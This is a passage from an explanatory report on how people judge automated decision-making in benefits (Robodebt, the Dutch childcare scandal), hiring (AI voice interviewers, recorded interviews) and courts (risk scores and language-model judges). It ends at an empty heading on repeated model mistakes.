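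It is debatable how much more claimants' views should count than non-claimants'. Non-claimants pay for the system, and many of them will need it one day. But a wrongful refusal doesn't harm them now, and Dong's results suggest that they can't reliably say what claimants want even when they try. An agency can at least recruit enough claimants to report their answers separately.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

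Dong's participants knew how many extra mistakes each program would make, and the claimant got a faster answer in return. People caught up in Australia's Robodebt scheme had neither this information nor a faster answer. Robodebt was the popular name for an automated search for overpaid benefits, some of them paid as long ago as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. It began as a pilot in early 2015. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

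The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax office records. Services Australia, the government agency that pays benefits, says that when a difference remained unexplained, it calculated the debt from averaged tax office income. In effect, this assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She now appears to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), her supposed debt is:

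(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are unsteady.

The calculation was automated, but people had decided to treat an average as proof of a debt. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, as BTW Media points out. The new scheme applied it on a much larger scale and expected recipients to supply their old pay details. Anyone who had thrown away a payslip from 2011 would have found it hard to prove that the calculation was wrong.

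The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

The public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, almost three years later. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

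Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies. A successful appeal helped the person who brought it, but the agency could keep using the same method on everyone else.

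The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, more than all the debts it had raised.

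### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software calculated the debts in Australia, but in the Netherlands it mainly helped choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model scored applications partly on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory.

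People were responsible for the harshest parts of the system. If parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution, or could not document it, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance, which sometimes came to tens of thousands of euros. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. A more accurate risk model would not have changed either practice.

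In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families whose allowance it had stopped in 2014. The highest administrative court continued to accept the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. Early estimates suggested that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state later recognised more.

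Both governments made recipients prove that they had done nothing wrong, and both took years to respond to complaints, so neither scandal shows how people would feel about a lawful automated system that corrected its errors quickly. But both give claimants good reason to ask what happens after a mistake, as well as how often mistakes will happen.

### What British surveys have asked

Universal Credit relies heavily on automation. *Metadata for Automating Universal Credit, 2022-2023* (Currie, 2024) lists eligibility decisions, monthly payments and fraud detection among its uses. Yet *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) found that only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The survey defined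 AI as technology for "complex tasks commonly thought to require human reasoning and logic", which would exclude much of the simple arithmetic in a benefits system.

Respondents rated separately how beneficial and how concerning it would be to use AI for "assessing eligibility for welfare benefits". While 47% thought it very or fairly beneficial, 59% were very or fairly concerned, and some were both. Concern had risen from 44% in the 2022/23 survey, but the increase is approximate because that survey left out Northern Ireland and had a different mix of respondents.

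The survey then listed possible benefits and let people choose as many as they liked.

| Possible benefit of using AI to assess eligibility | Chose it |
|---|---|
| Faster than welfare officers | 52% |
| Saves money spent on staff | 43% |
| Less likely than welfare officers to discriminate against some groups | 39% |
| Reduces human error | 39% |
| More accurate than welfare officers | 23% |

More people thought that AI would reduce human error than thought it would be more accurate. Both answers can be right, because a program can avoid an official's slips but make different mistakes. Quoting only the first figure would therefore exaggerate the public's confidence. The two most common worries, each chosen by 60%, were that officials would rely too much on the technology and that it would fail to account for individual differences. The second worry reflects the wish for individual attention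 that also appeared in Qin's meta-analysis.

It is less clear how much people value a right of appeal. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI in general, 65% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human specialist. But in Dong's British study, telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their ratings, even though they believed it. People may like an appeal when they see it on a list but give it little weight when thinking about speed and errors. Robodebt's history suggests that people shouldn't rely too much on appeals.

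Opinion also divides along political lines. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used the same survey to calculate a net benefit score, which is each person's rating of the benefit minus their level of concern, on a scale from −3 to +3. For welfare eligibility, the average was −0.6 among the most left-wing third of respondents and +0.2 among the most right-wing third, the widest left–right gap for any of the eight uses of AI in the survey. The left-wing group was more worried that the technology would be inaccurate (43% against 28%) and that it would discriminate (23% against 8%). Some of this divide may reflect attitudes to welfare rather than AI, since people who want stricter enforcement could welcome a program they expect to apply the rules without exceptions.

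People can respond more favourably when the task is described differently. In an older survey, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people were particularly positive about using AI "to identify people in need of financial support". Biały and colleagues also observe that attitudes vary with whether people associate a use of AI with care or with control. The same comparison of tax and benefit records could find both people who are missing out on money and people who have received too much, so support for the first purpose should not count as support for the second.

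Evidence about fraud detection is thinner. In the *Survey of public perceptions of fraud, error and debt*, carried out for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, 56% thought the government was doing too little to reduce fraud and error in the welfare system, and 7% thought it was doing too much. These answers show demand for more enforcement, but people could want officials to do it. A more recent Ipsos poll, from 2026, found that more people saw risks than benefits in public-sector AI, according to Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*. That question covered public services in general, so it does not show what people think about an algorithm that flags suspicious claims.

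### Whether claimants who distrust officials prefer automation

Someone who has had a bad experience with a benefits officer might plausibly prefer a program, but these studies did not test this. The 39% who thought AI less likely to discriminate may include such people, but the survey did not establish whether they distrusted officials or had ever claimed benefits. Dong and colleagues did not compare claimants who trusted officials with those who didn't.

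The indirect evidence gives it little support. People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most uses of AI than people on higher incomes, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and other differences. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% of the public, although only 198 Black people took part. Black participants in the American study of welfare reviewers did not clearly prefer an algorithm, even to an official of another race.

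Dong's British study suggests why distrust of officials may not lead people to prefer a program. The less participants liked a program, the more they expected to lose trust in the government if it replaced public servants with that program. The correlation across the 20 combinations of speed and error was 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants. Participants apparently held the government responsible for the program's performance. A claimant who sees a program as the agency's own tool has little reason to trust it more than the agency.

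## Applicants' choices between human and AI recruiters

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. When applicants could choose whether a human recruiter or an AI interviewed them, 78% chose the AI. Yet in surveys, large majorities say they don't want AI to decide who gets a job.

### An interview with a recruiter or a voice agent

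The experiment ran from March to June 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-centre staff for large American and European firms. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, and most applicants were in their twenties. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly allocated 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the applicant choose between the two in the other 13,396 cases.

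The AI was a voice agent, a system built on a language model that spoke with applicants by phone. It began each call by saying that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. It then followed the same guide as the human recruiters, asking about experience, career goals and working hours, and could ask follow-up questions. After the interview, applicants took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

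Applicants were therefore choosing only their interviewer, since a human recruiter would evaluate them either way. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they conducted themselves, whereas the AI's interviews went to a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant. Anyone who hoped to charm the decision-maker, as some participants in Claudy's hiring vignettes did, had a good reason to choose the human, but most applicants chose the AI.

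| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 46 | 54 | 17% |

The table uses the 2025 version of the paper. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites the 2026 version and puts the table's last increase at 18%. In that version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Retention rose because more people started work. Among those who started, 82% in both groups were still employed a month later.

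Of the company's recruiters, 61% had expected the AI to conduct lower-quality interviews and 48% had expected lower retention. One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI covered more of the guide, an average of 6.8 topics against 5.5. Human recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement. Recruiters also scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own. They knew which were which, so they may have been more lenient towards applicants they had not met. They also gave less weight to the interview and more to the English test when the AI had asked the questions.

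About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and 7% because of a technical failure.

In a survey after the interview, applicants rated AI and human interviewers about equally for fairness and comfort, but found the AI less natural. About 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. These figures are based on only 84 complaints, and only 14% of those invited completed the survey. Women in earlier experiments were more willing to choose an algorithm when the alternative was a man, but complaints made after an interview can't show whether fear of discrimination influenced these applicants' choices.

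The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended.

### How much of the choice was convenience

The AI could interview people at any hour, including straight after they received the invitation. Among people who applied online and eventually started a job, the first attempt at an interview came after 0.6 days on average with the AI and 1.9 days with a human. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI may have been popular because applicants found it convenient, thought it more objective and liked a more standardised interview, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

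Among applicants who came to a recruitment office in person, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied online. The in-person applicants gained less from being able to take a call at home, so if the two groups were otherwise similar, convenience would explain only part of the preference. But the groups may have differed in other ways, and choosing the AI might still have saved applicants at the office from waiting for a recruiter.

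The way the company offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. When applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Since they were already talking to the AI, the easiest choice was to continue. At the offices, recruiters asked the question themselves, so applicants who preferred the AI had to tell a recruiter. The 69% is therefore better evidence of a real preference, although some of those applicants may have thought that accepting the company's new system would make a good impression.

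General opinions about AI made only a modest difference. Among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them positively at work, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative effect.

Applicants who chose the AI hoping to start work sooner were probably disappointed. For successful online applicants whose interviewer was assigned at random, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a human one, though that difference could have been due to chance.

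Most applicants who would have preferred a human recruiter apparently still went through with an AI interview when it was the only one available. About 22% of applicants given a choice asked for a human, but only about 5% of the interviews assigned to the AI ended in a refusal.

### What an employer can infer from the choice

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human, and 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning, compared with 49.8. An employer who noticed this could treat the choice as evidence about an applicant.

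Suppose that half of all applicants are strong, and that 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. These figures are invented, but they make the overall share 78%, as in the experiment. The employer could then calculate:

chance that someone who chose the AI is strong = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ 0.78 = 45%

chance that someone who chose the human is strong = (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ 0.22 = 68%

A strong applicant who chose the AI interview because it suited her schedule would now look worse than average. The actual differences in test scores were small, so the real signal may be much weaker than in this example.

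Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper, *Choice as Signal*, in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model what would happen if employers drew such conclusions. They considered three situations.

| Situation | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Applicants overall | Employers |
| Employers use the choice, and applicants don't know | Employers and high-ability applicants | Low-ability applicants |
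| Employers use the choice, and applicants know | Employers and high-ability applicants, slightly | Low-ability applicants |

In the first situation, applicants pick the interview in which they expect to look better. Employers don't correct for this, so they hire more people, including some poor matches. In the second, employers choose more accurately at the expense of weaker applicants. Knowing about the practice does not fully protect those applicants. They can imitate stronger ones, but presumably only by taking an interview in which they expect to do worse. The simulations gave the best overall results when employers combined human and AI screening.

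These predictions come from a model. The experiment did not show employers penalising anyone for their choice. Recruiters who handled online applications could see that the AI had done an interview, but not whether the applicant had chosen it. Hiding the choice works only if some applicants don't get one, because otherwise the interviewer's identity reveals it. Chicago Booth suggests limiting how employers use such information or assigning interviewers arbitrarily. Without such measures, a right to ask for a human may expose the people it is meant to protect, because using it reveals something about them to the employer.

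### Recorded interviews and who drops out

In the Philippines, both the human and AI interviewers held conversations with applicants. Many employers instead ask applicants to record answers to set questions without an interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested how this affects applicants' willingness to continue. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications.

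They told applicants that they had passed the first stage and randomly varied the next step. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Another 94 were invited to a live interview on Zoom, and 2,535 were invited to record answers to five questions. The recordings were either audio or video, and the researchers told applicants whether an AI or the hiring team would assess them. The figures for the four kinds of recorded interview are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

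| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% |
| Live interview | 68% |
| Recorded audio, human assessor | 44% |
| Recorded audio, AI assessor | 42% |
| Recorded video, human assessor | 39% |
| Recorded video, AI assessor | 36% |

Completion was about 3 percentage points lower among people told that an AI would judge them, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between live and recorded interviews was 28 points. The live group was small, so its 68% completion rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. These applicants apparently cared much more about having someone to talk to than about who would assess their answers.

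Employers lost strong candidates as well as weak or half-hearted ones. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 70% completed the live interview and 40% completed the recorded one.

Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. The evidence that recording caused this gap is borderline, and Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race. They also asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine an invitation to one of the two kinds of interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10, against 7.8) and believed the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35%, against 21%). Applicants who think an invitation takes the employer almost no effort may reasonably doubt that it means much.

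An AI tool and professional recruiters then separately scored the 1,019 completed recordings. Compared with the recruiters, the AI gave higher scores to women and under-represented racial minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants) and lower scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. Shortlists based on the AI's scores had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher than shortlists based on the recruiters' scores, and a share of minority applicants over 7 points higher.

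A difference in scores doesn't show which assessor was biased. The AI worked only from transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants. But the AI's scores generally predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well, measured by new jobs, employment and seniority. Women were more likely than men to abandon a type of interview in which the AI tended to rate them more highly than recruiters did. However, the women who left might have scored differently from those who stayed.

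### When the AI makes the decision

Applicants are less enthusiastic about AI when it evaluates them than when it only asks questions. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) had participants write a job application and decide whether to submit it. A successful application paid more than not applying. Each participant made this decision for four kinds of evaluator: a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human. Using ChatGPT alone instead of a human alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Applications also fell when a human and ChatGPT worked together.

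The reduction came mostly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. ChatGPT gave women in this group the best scores of any group, yet they applied least often. But in an earlier field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, which Irlenbusch and colleagues cite, the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs. The effect on women therefore seems to depend on the job, the procedure or what they have heard about the AI.

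Stronger applicants may also choose differently when the algorithm judges them. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons in which high performers leaned towards an algorithm and low performers towards a human recruiter, the opposite of the pattern in the Philippines. People who expect to do well on measurable criteria may want an algorithm to judge them on those criteria without particularly wanting one to interview them.

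*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would match them with employers than when they learned that humans would, or learned nothing about who did the matching. Employers may therefore have a reason not to disclose that they use AI, because they could get more applicants that way.

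In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2026), participants completed tasks and then chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as a manager, would decide whether to hire them or a rival. They chose the algorithm more often when they knew that it ignored gender. Explaining how it worked had no such effect, although in the Dublin experiment explanations had raised trust among participants who imagined themselves as litigants. People may trust a system more after an explanation and still prefer the alternative. The managers were overconfident on average, and they became more willing to hand over their decisions to the algorithm after learning how well they had picked workers.

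Some applicants may want a person involved even if that means more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American jobseekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Human involvement influenced their choices about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The systems were hypothetical, though, and someone who had just lost a job to a wrongful rejection might weigh human involvement and accuracy differently.

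### Why surveys find so much more opposition

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 Americans, more than 70% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and about two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions (Tech Brew, *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring*, 2023). In a later YouGov poll, 64% of Britons called it unacceptable to filter job applications with AI (TechRadar, *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*). Middle-class households were more likely to accept it than working-class ones (30% against 20%).

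The stage of the hiring process is part of the explanation. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* found more mixed opinions about AI that reviews applications than about AI that makes the final decision. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,832 jobseekers by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, candidates would accept AI interviews if there were human review and clear rules. The applicants in the Philippines knew there would be human review. Someone could, without contradiction, have chosen the AI there and told Pew that AI should never make the final decision.

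The hiring stage alone can't explain why the Monash applicants barely reacted to news that an AI would assess them. The human alternative also matters. At Monash, it was a stranger who would watch or listen to a recording later, so a human assessor offered no more conversation than the AI did. In the Philippines, it was a busy recruiter with a standard list of questions. People who answer a survey may picture an attentive manager who would notice qualities that their CV leaves out, and they are much less likely to prefer an AI to that manager.

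Experience with AI could make people's opinions of it more or less favorable. Applicants in the Philippines chose an interviewer for one specific conversation, and some heard the AI before deciding. They were fairly optimistic about the technology, with 47% of survey respondents expecting it to affect them positively at work and 19% negatively. Americans are warier of AI, and in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

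Bad experiences may account for some of the hostility. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 38% of candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. About 51% of those who had completed one had either never heard back or were still waiting. The survey had no comparable figure for human interviews, and employers sometimes fail to reply after those too. The 38% is not comparable with the 5% who refused in the Philippines, because people who have applied for many jobs have had many chances to withdraw.

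The stakes also differed, though none of these studies varied them separately. The Philippine jobs were entry-level, in an industry with high turnover, and applicants often approached several recruitment firms at once, so they could try elsewhere if an AI interview went badly. A candidate for a senior post who gets one interview in six months has more to lose from a technical failure and more reason to want to meet the person who will decide.

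## Whether algorithmic judges are as accurate and impartial as people think

People who choose an algorithm often expect it to be impartial, as in Claudy's first study, and people who refuse one often doubt it is accurate. A judge is consistent if it always gives the same answer for the same file, accurate if its answers are correct, and impartial if irrelevant facts about a person, such as race or charm, don't affect its answers. A machine can be consistent without being accurate or impartial.

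### How human judges decide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and on the risk scores that courts use for bail, sentencing and parole. They divide what may influence a prediction into three parts. *X* stands for recorded facts, such as age and earlier convictions. *U* stands for relevant information that the records leave out, such as signs of remorse. *ε* stands for noise, which includes the judge's tiredness and anything striking about the defendant that says little about the risk. A score uses only the first, while a judge may respond to all three:

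algorithm's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The judge therefore has more to go on, but also more to be misled by.

Research has found plenty of noise in judges' decisions. Some judges decide randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases very differently from their colleagues. Some patterns in rulings suggest the gambler's fallacy, in which a judge who has just ruled one way is less likely to rule that way again. In experiments, judges have also shown bias against people outside their own group and let irrelevant numbers influence their decisions.

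Judges may also use fewer factors than they say. In one bail experiment, a rule with two factors best described how 75.5% of participants decided. American federal judges who listed up to 13 factors in trademark disputes appeared to rely on two.

Some disagreement between judges comes from differing values rather than error, though. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release someone who commits a crime, and an algorithm can't settle that question by predicting better.

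### How well risk scores predict

Researchers usually measure a risk score by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 gives the higher score to the person who did not reoffend in about three in ten such pairs. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial. Another found 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies with more than 500 people.

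The percentage of correct predictions can make a tool look much better than it is. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Most studies also measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on where the police look.

Comparing scores with judges is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this in 2018 using bail cases that courts had assigned at random to stricter and more lenient judges. They trained an algorithm and simulated its decisions. In the most favourable simulations, it cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9% without more crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities.

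The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They relied too heavily on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their inconsistency.

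However, Kleinberg's algorithm was built for research. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler score that American courts do use, and found that its recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges' decisions did and were unnecessarily harsh on cash bail. Whether people are right to think an algorithm is more accurate than a judge may therefore depend on the algorithm.

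Whether a score is impartial depends partly on the definition. The invented example below concerns two groups of 1,000 people whose reoffending rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend after a high-risk label | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

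In each group, 75% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, so the label means the same thing in both. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label as a similar person in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't keep both the meaning of the label and the error rates equal across them.

Of 11 studies of pretrial tools, most found that the tools performed similarly across racial groups, and three found that they performed worse for defendants of colour. These studies mostly checked whether a risk label meant the same thing in each group, so they could have missed differences in error rates like those in the table.

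### Language models that follow the rules

In at least some experiments, language models seem closer than human judges to the impartial machine people imagine. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Like law students before it, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant but had influenced the federal judges.

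In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another test, in which judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges' answers were inconsistent, and some contained mistakes of fact or law, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thought this consistency might also be a weakness. He compared the models to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

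Rigidity is a problem when the law leaves room for judgement. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the litigants made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

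A worker who wants attention to her unusual circumstances may therefore gain little from a model that can read her letter. The models in this experiment would have treated her consistently, and perhaps correctly under the written rule, but with little individual attention.

### Language models that are easily swayed

A model that ignores a sympathetic defendant may still favour the side with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty models, or versions of models with different settings, then chose the winner. These models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and smaller models such as GPT-5 nano.

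Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, two advocates should each win about half the time if the quality of their arguments makes no difference. The researchers measured how far the results departed from that:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the judge's persuadability is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. That is 25 percentage points away from an even split.

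Every model was persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

Some persuasion is desirable, since a hearing is pointless if no argument can change the result. The arguments differed in substance as well as style. An advocate model given the arguments from the real case tended to beat the same model without them, though only slightly. The cases were deliberately hard, so advocacy would probably matter less in a routine benefits appeal. The study also didn't test human judges, whom a good barrister may sway just as much.

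It is harder to defend a ruling that depends on the order of the arguments. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5 nano had seemed one of the least persuadable judges, apparently because it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones. But when given only one side's arguments, it changed its ruling easily.

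*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simplified criminal cases. The order of incriminating and exonerating evidence influenced GPT-4o and, less strongly, GPT-5.2. Instructions designed to reduce the bias did not reliably remove it. A model that gives the same answer to the same file every time may therefore still change its answer when the evidence is reordered. This weakens the idea that a model decides only on the merits, but it is no reason to prefer human judges, who are also susceptible to such effects.

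### Whom language models favour

Models can also treat people differently because of who they are. *Do you feel 'judged' by AI?* (Steigman, 2026) reports a study in which Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by leading AI models with the choices of about 1,000 people. The decisions involved lending to a small business owner, trusting a babysitter, rating a boss and donating to a charity's founder.

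People and models both favoured individuals who seemed competent, honest and kind. People formed an overall impression, while models rated each quality more separately and followed a more rigid pattern. Some models also decided differently depending on a person's age, religion or gender when everything else was identical. They often favoured older people but sometimes did the opposite, and religion had especially clear effects on decisions about money. These biases were sometimes stronger and more systematic than people's.

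None of these were court cases, but they show why consistency is weak evidence of impartiality. A model can be consistent and still biased, for example by always lending less to members of one religion. In a more legal setting, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that a person's prestige influenced models less than it influenced people, but that models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged.

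Bias can also favour institutions. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI for figures the law might consider reasonable, such as how long a traffic stop should take or how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one. The models answered each question 20 times.

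The models' answers broadly resembled people's, but they varied less and tended to favour governments and corporations. They were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. For someone challenging a benefits agency, a slight lean towards the government would matter more than the model's views on race or religion, because the government is always the opponent. But Patel and colleagues regard these results as suggestive. They asked short questions without any evidence or argument, and a model that read a full file might answer differently.

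All these findings will go out of date quickly. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and even the newer models in these experiments have successors. The weaker order effects in GPT-5.2 suggest that some faults shrink as models improve. An agency would still have to test the model it plans to use, since Dover and Lerman found that two models could judge the same person in opposite ways.

### When fewer mistakes fall on fewer people

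A more accurate judge can be worse for some of the people it judges. In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 cases, and its officials get 12% wrong in every group of claimants. An algorithm gets only 8% wrong overall, but it gets 40% wrong among the 500 cases from one group, perhaps people with irregular earnings whose records it misreads.

| Claimants | Officials' mistakes | Algorithm's mistakes |
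|---|---|---|
| The group (500) | 60 (12%) | 200 (40%) |
| Everyone else (9,500) | 1,140 (12%) | 600 (6.3%) |
| All (10,000) | 1,200 (12%) | 800 (8%) |

The algorithm is more accurate, because it makes 400 fewer mistakes. It may also be more consistent, if it always gives the same answer to the same file while officials disagree with each other. But it is much less impartial, because mistakes in the group more than triple, from 60 to 200, while mistakes for everyone else fall.

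This algorithm would pass Nevada's 90% test because 92% of its decisions are correct, so the average would not reveal the problem. An auditor who checked 200 cases at random would see about ten from the group, with perhaps four mistakes among them, and might not realise that the mistakes had anything in common. To find the pattern, the auditor would have to suspect the group in advance and check many more of its cases.

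The total number of mistakes doesn't settle whether the agency should use the algorithm. Someone who cares only about that total would accept it, while someone who thinks no group should bear such a burden would refuse. But both could accept it if the agency can identify the 500 cases and leave them to officials. The agency would then make 60 + 600 = 660 mistakes, fewer than either the officials or the algorithm would make alone, and the group would be no worse off than before.

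### Why one model repeats the same mistake

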